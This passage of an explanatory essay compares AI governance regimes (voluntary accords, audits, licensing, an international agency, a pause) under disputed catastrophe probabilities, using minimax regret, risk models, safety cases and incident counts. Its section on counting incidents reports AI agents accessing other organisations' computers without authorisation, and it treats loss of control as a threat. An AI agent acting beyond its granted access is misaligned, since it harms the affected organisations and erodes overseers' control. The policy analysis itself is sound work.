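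This explains the order of the policies better than the size of their effects. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' medians for each would combine to a total reduction of 65%, and the superforecasters' to 36%. For the whole package, the experts instead gave 50% and the superforecasters 42%, which are closer together. Neither answer contradicts the separate forecasts, because two policies might prevent the same false alarm and medians from different questions don't have to fit together. But people who were unsure how to combine six effects might also have settled on a number near 50%.

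The estimates for failsafe reviews raise a similar doubt. Multiplying the chance of an event by how many times it raises the risk gives the share of catastrophes in which that event would have occurred. For a mistaken nuclear attack before 2030, the superforecasters' medians were a 0.1% chance and a threefold increase in risk, which gives 0.3%. For a deliberate attack, they were a 0.5% chance and a 6.7-fold increase, which gives about 3.4%. If nearly all nuclear catastrophes begin in one of these two ways, and the proportions stay the same until 2045, a review that prevented every mistaken attack would reduce the risk by about 8%. The superforecasters estimated a 10% reduction from failsafe reviews, although no review would catch every mistake. Some participants thought that reviews would also improve decisions about deliberate attacks, which could account for the difference. The same calculation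 for the experts gives a maximum reduction of about 49%, so their estimate of 20% is easier to explain.

The Delphi study is the best reason to suspect that people habitually choose a number in the middle when they expect a vague effort to help but not to solve the problem. Its experts didn't know which policies they were judging, and the dangers ranged from weapons to the concentration of power, but on average they still forecast that the risk would fall by about half. Perhaps they all imagined policies that would work about equally well, but the habit seems at least as likely an explanation.

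Researchers could test this without waiting for a catastrophe by randomly assigning some forecasters to judge all six nuclear policies together and others to judge only the three that the experts thought weakest. The experts' median estimates imply that those three would together reduce the risk by about a quarter. If forecasters who judged only those three still estimated a reduction of about half, governments should place little weight on the size of such estimates, even if the ranking of individual policies remained useful.

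## How can AI governance regimes be compared on such evidence?

By late 2026, governments and researchers had adopted or proposed several kinds of regime for the most advanced AI. The mildest is a voluntary accord, such as the September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel to report incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures have no means of enforcement or verification.

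Stricter regimes make companies assess their systems and may also require outside audits. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish assessments of risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe both laws in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

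Under licensing, a company needs a regulator's permission to build or release a system. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed rules that a licence could contain, including a minimum share of computing power for safety research and a monthly ceiling on risk. The economist Gan (2026) compares such rules in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

An international agency might inspect companies everywhere. The nearest existing body is a network of national safety institutes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) mentions this network among the institutions that must divide limited resources between many risks.

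The most drastic option is a pause. In November 2026, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Countries look unlikely to negotiate a pause for now, since President Trump opposes any global regulation that would control or stifle AI.

### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

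In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar events in the past, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

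The first two ways work for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to destroy the world's agriculture. Nobody has comparable data or theory for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the AI forecasts as guesses.

They also argue that a good track record wouldn't show that a forecaster is right about tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different questions, with true probabilities anywhere from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%. By their calculation, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before the first had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

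Those numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 140,000 questions would be enough. An observer would need only the 1,400 or so about events with a chance below 1%. So an observer can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks in fields with many such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about AI, because nobody has 1,400 independent questions about AI catastrophes.

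Their other main argument is about legitimacy. They say a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing open AI models, for example, it should be able to explain to the people who lose out why the risk justifies their sacrifice.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by comparing AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching it had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Cost-benefit analysis often has to use imprecise and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. A government that rejects licensing as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below some level, even if it never states that level. This is a good reason to state the assumed level, although stating it doesn't make it more accurate.

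Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities help people communicate and reason about unprecedented events. In her example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then cuts off power across the United States for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of existential risk to one in 1,000, while the second, who had expected the attack, barely changes his.

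The first person's numbers contradict each other. If she gives the attack a 1% chance and extinction a one-in-a-million chance, her estimate of extinction risk after the attack can't be higher than one in 10,000. But this supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have found the mistake if she had only called the risk "remote" and later "worrying".

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can be assigned without a record of similar events. They could accept that definition and still deny that one person's degree of belief justifies restricting another person's freedom.

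Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The claim about restrictions is also a forecast of how a policy would affect the risk of an unprecedented event, so it faces the same difficulties. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

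One recommendation is to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Policies could also be required to do good if the risk is high. To apply either test, a government needs to know which of its choices depend on the level of risk.

### Which comparisons need the level of risk?

A regime is worth its cost if

baseline risk × fractional reduction × loss > cost.

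Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, and a regime would cut the risk by 25% and cost $500 billion. The regime breaks even at a baseline risk of 2%. It is worth adopting at 3%, where it prevents an expected loss of $750 billion, but not at 0.4%, where it prevents only $100 billion. Experts and superforecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI by about this much, so whether a government should adopt the regime could depend on which group is right.

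Even the baseline is hard to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. Two forecasters could give different baselines simply because they disagree about how much of this work would happen without a new law.

If licensing and audits cost the same, but licensing cuts the risk by 30% and audits cut it by 20%, licensing is better whatever the baseline risk. If the baseline is 3%, licensing removes 0.9 percentage points and audits remove 0.6. If it is 0.1%, they remove 0.03 and 0.02 points. Neither may be worth its cost, but a government that has decided to adopt one can choose between them without knowing the baseline risk.

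If licensing costs $100 billion more than audits, the choice between them again depends on the baseline risk. The extra ten percentage points of reduction are worth the extra money only if that risk is above 1%.

The comparison also assumes that a regime cuts risk by the same percentage whatever the baseline risk, which might not be true. If the risk is high because reckless companies ignore rules, licensing might cut it by only 10%.

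The percentage by which a rule reduces risk can also change for a purely mathematical reason. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, researching safety and making AI more capable. One rule moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, a reduction of 32%. With a lower baseline, it cuts the chance from 25% to 14%, a reduction of 44%. In both cases the rule roughly halves the total hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the period. But halving the hazard prevents a smaller share of catastrophes when the danger is so high that one is likely anyway.

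Gan's figures are scenarios, not estimates of the real risk. But his main question was whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety, and the answer changes at the same point under both baselines.

An international agency that controlled all large AI systems might make it less likely that people lose control of AI, but more likely that a small group uses AI to seize power. Suppose it cuts the first risk by 40% and raises the second by 40%, and the two outcomes would be equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 3% and the risk of a seizure of power starts at 1%, the agency reduces the total risk by 0.8 percentage points. If the starting risks are reversed, it increases the total by the same amount.

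Whether the agency would help depends on which risk is larger, catastrophe from conflicting goals or catastrophe from concentrated power. If forecasters had exaggerated both tenfold, the conclusion would be the same. But the AI experts in the Delphi survey gave the two almost the same probability, about 17% and 18%, so their answers can't settle whether the agency would help.

### The smallest worst-case regret

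A government that can't agree on a baseline can use the minimax regret rule, which means choosing the regime whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the loss from the regime it chose minus the loss from the regime that would have been best if it had known the baseline.

The table applies the rule to baselines of 0.1% and 3%, again with a loss of $100 trillion. The costs and reductions are invented. The columns for each baseline show the regime's cost plus the remaining expected loss. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

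| Regime | Cost | Cut in risk | Total at 0.1% | Total at 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 100 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Voluntary accord | 10 | 5% | 105 | 2,860 | 760 |
| Mandatory audits | 50 | 20% | 130 | 2,450 | 350 |
| Licensing | 300 | 35% | 365 | 2,250 | 265 |
| International agency | 600 | 50% | 650 | 2,100 | 550 |
| Negotiated pause | 3,000 | 70% | 3,030 | 3,900 | 2,930 |

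Doing nothing is best if the risk is 0.1%, and the agency is best if it is 3%. Licensing is best in neither case, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. A government that chooses a pause risks wasting $2.9 trillion. *Dark Speculation* raises this danger when it asks what happens if a regulator dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe.

The rule leaves the dispute over probabilities unresolved, because somebody has to decide how high the upper baseline should be, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about the range. The rule picks audits if the upper baseline is between about 0.5% and 2.7%, licensing from there to 5.7%, the agency from there to about 27%, and the pause above that.

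The result also depends on which options are considered. If other countries refuse to create the agency, licensing becomes the best choice at 3%, and the largest regret from choosing audits falls from $350 billion to $200 billion. The government should now choose audits over licensing, although nothing about either has changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding or removing options that nobody expects to adopt.

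A government that gave the two baselines even odds could minimise the expected total. It would then choose audits, at $1,290 billion, slightly less than licensing at $1,308 billion. In this example, having a rough probability changes the choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter than either method because it sets the baseline risk of catastrophe at zero. Audits would then cost $50 billion and prevent no catastrophe, so they would pass only if they did at least $50 billion of good in other ways, such as reducing fraud or everyday software failures. A government that finds a policy that passes should adopt it, but applying the test to every regime would mean rejecting licensing even if the actual risk were 10%.

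Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to do without likelihoods altogether. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they collect varied scenarios for four kinds of threat, including loss of control and concentration of power, and ask how many of them a given government power would help with. They point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans didn't anticipate a disease people could spread without symptoms.

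Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the powers by several rules, such as favouring those that help without serious side effects or that matter in the worst scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When they counted only powers that would decisively stop a crisis, containing AI systems already in use came first and mobilising institutions nearly dropped out of the ranking.

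In this small pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of 65 powers, and they did the rating themselves. Leaving out likelihoods also gives far-fetched scenarios as much weight as plausible ones, so a power that helps in ten very unlikely scenarios would rank above one that helps only in the most likely scenario. The method is probably better for deciding what to prepare than for deciding whether to restrict AI development.

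### Splitting the path to harm into steps

Governments could make better comparisons if they could test parts of a forecast. One approach is to build a risk model, which splits the path to a catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability. For a cyberattack, the model might include how many people attempt one, how likely they are to find a weakness and avoid detection, and how much damage they do. A regime might change particular steps. For example, licensing might make it harder for attackers to get a capable AI model, and mandatory reporting might help defenders notice an attack sooner.

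Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to find out what makes such models unreliable. One difficulty is that most models treat the steps as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping attackers hide it.

Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 6% chance of success. But suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of completing all four is now 33%. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, since five quantities have ten pairs that could be related, and ten quantities have 45.

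Nobody can list every path to a catastrophe, so the workshop's participants thought that many current methods may give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound of 0.5% would be enough to show that a cheap regime is worthwhile, but not that a system is safe enough to license, because the missing paths could add another 5 percentage points.

Jackson and colleagues think agreement between risk models on the ranking of policies may matter more for decisions than agreement on the level of risk. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but both show policy A preventing more damage than policy B. That is enough to choose between two regimes with the same cost. But models that omit the same path to harm will share the same bias. If both risk models leave out theft of AI models by foreign governments, both will underestimate the benefit of a regime that protects against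 it.

Some steps can be tested. The laboratory trial of chatbots and novices, for example, measured one step on the path to an engineered epidemic. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. If better trials kept finding no effect, a model that assumed novices' success would double would need revision. But researchers usually test the steps where experiments are safe and legal, and no experiment can show how often someone who could cause a catastrophe would choose to do so.

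### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every risk model could contain a serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* how to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report can only provide P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. In one example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

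A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Both figures come from established fields, so the chance of a serious flaw in a model of AI catastrophe must be much higher.

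The chance that a model is wrong affects comparisons between regimes as well as estimates of the risk under each one. Suppose a model estimates a risk of 0.1% with audits and 0.01% with licensing, so licensing appears to cut the risk by 90%. If there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 3% under either regime, the overall risk is 0.39% with audits and 0.31% with licensing, a reduction of only 21%. An argument that a regime would nearly eliminate a risk therefore has to be almost certainly sound, a much stricter requirement than for an argument that it would cut the risk by a fifth.

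The correction can also lower an estimate. For example, an argument may imply a 75% chance of catastrophe. If there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is 38%. Ord and colleagues focus on upward corrections because they write about arguments that a risk is tiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the chance of a flaw is itself a guess, since no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are rarely available, but show that even crude ones are enough to tell when an estimate is too low to believe. A second, independent argument also helps, because if each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is only 1%. But two AI risk models that use the same experts and the same tests of AI systems are far from independent.

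A licensing authority would meet this problem whenever a company submitted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a regulator would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ is 0.95. A regulator who was 90% confident in each would be only 48% confident in the conclusion.

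Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case might be stronger if several different arguments supported the same claim. Even so, a regulator who is 95% confident that a system is safe can't ignore the remaining 5% doubt if she wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 0.1%. She would have to judge how dangerous the system would be if the safety case failed.

### Counting incidents

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, accessed other organisations' computers without authorisation. Such incidents are plausible precursors of a loss of control and, unlike catastrophes, are frequent enough to count, so a government could use them to compare regimes.

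By the earlier calculation, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the incident rate if they expect about 47 incidents under the old rules and 23 under the new ones. If companies had 24 independent incidents a year before a reform, researchers would need about two years of data before the reform and another two after it.

Mandatory reporting can raise the number of reported incidents even when fewer incidents occur. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and companies report 20% of them. A new law halves the number of incidents and raises the share reported to 80%. Reported incidents double from 20 to 40, so the law seems to have failed. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, which would also raise the number of reported incidents. They also mentioned a NASA system that collects aviation safety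 reports that companies were reluctant to give directly to regulators.

One way to correct for this is to have auditors search a random sample of companies' records and check how many of the incidents they find had already been reported. If companies had reported 12 of 20 incidents the auditors found, the reporting rate is about 60%, and 30 reports imply about 50 incidents. But incidents that don't appear in a company's own records will be missing from both the reports and the audits, so even the corrected number is likely to be too low. The government would need to start the audits before the new law takes effect to have a baseline for the later figures.

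The number of incidents also depends on how much companies test. Many of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were testing or training their agents. If a regime made testing expensive, companies might test less and so have fewer incidents, but release more dangerous systems. Researchers should therefore count incidents per hour of agent use, and count those in tests separately.

Even with an accurate count of AI incidents, estimating how close each one came to catastrophe would be more uncertain than it is for nuclear reactors. When an AI agent breaks into another company's network, for example, nobody can yet calculate how much more would have had to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow.

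### Forecasts of a regime that will resolve

People who support a regime usually expect it to have effects long before any catastrophe. They expect companies to obey it, inspectors to catch those that don't, and dangerous projects to stop or slow down. These forecasts resolve within a few years, so the methods for scoring ordinary forecasts apply to them.

Suppose forecasters expect a licensing law to cover the companies responsible for 80% of the risk, and expect inspectors to detect 60% of dangerous projects at those companies and stop half of the ones they detect. They would then estimate that the law removes 24% of the risk (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). If inspectors turn out to detect only 30%, the estimate falls to 12%. Forecasters can accept this correction however much they disagree about the level of risk without the law.

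A regulator can measure detection in advance by hiring a team to hide forbidden projects and seeing how many the inspectors find. If they find 12 out of 20, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. A company that wants to cheat might hide its projects better than the team did, so the result is best read as an upper limit.

Some rules are much easier to check than others. Gan cites work suggesting that monitoring computer chips can verify limits on large training runs, and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running it for customers. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. If a licence requires companies to use a third of their computing power for safety, forecasters might correctly predict that every company will report doing so but be wrong about how the companies actually use it.

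The agreement between the United States and China has no inspections, but observers could check some of its outcomes. Forecasters could predict whether the two countries will hold their next exchange on AI no later than November 2026, as planned, and whether either government will use the incident channel within a day of a serious incident. A channel that nobody uses can't reduce the risk much. But frequent use would be only weak evidence that the channel reduces risk, since countries might use it most when relations are dangerous.

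For a pause, forecasters could predict how long it would delay the most capable systems and how much progress safety research would make in the meantime. Gan's model distinguishes between the risk from each month spent with existing systems and the risk from each step to a more capable one. Both forecasts matter because a pause prolongs the first risk and gives researchers time to reduce the second. If existing systems carry a 0.2% risk each month, a six-month pause adds about 1.2 percentage points. If the steps that follow carry a 10% risk, research during the pause has to cut that risk by at least 12% for the pause to reduce the total.

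Forecasts of delay and research progress can be scored, but estimates of the monthly risk can't. A supporter and an opponent of the pause could therefore both have excellent records on the forecasts that resolved and still disagree about whether the pause made the world safer.

### Adopting a regime in stages

A government can get more evidence by introducing a regime in stages. It could require audits for half of AI companies, chosen by lottery, in the first year and for the rest in the second. During the first year, it could compare incidents, costs and delays in the two groups. Every company would end up under the same rules, which may be easier to defend than leaving some out permanently.

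A trial period can be valuable even if it reveals nothing about catastrophes. Suppose a licensing regime would prevent an expected loss of $350 billion and is equally likely to cost $100 billion or $600 billion. Its expected cost equals its expected benefit, so adopting it without a trial would gain nothing on average. If a $30 billion trial showed the true cost, the government could adopt licensing only if it cost $100 billion, and would gain $95 billion on average (half of the $250 billion net benefit, minus $30 billion for the trial). The gain would be smaller if the trial delayed protection that turned out to be worth having.

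This works only if the government can reverse its decision. It can lift a temporary ban on releasing open models, although companies may lose business they never recover. Nobody can recall a model after its release, because anyone can keep a copy. That favours a short delay when researchers expect to learn something useful soon. An international agency with control over all advanced AI might refuse to give up its power, so founding one should require more certainty about its benefits than passing a law that expires after two years.

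A government can also decide in advance what would make it adopt stricter rules. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests reassessing plans when observable triggers occur, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Legislators who disagree about when a trigger will occur could still agree to require audits now and licences once it does.

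They would have to agree on how to measure the trigger. Mengesha and colleagues report that AI companies already use such thresholds, but that the thresholds differ substantially and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one.
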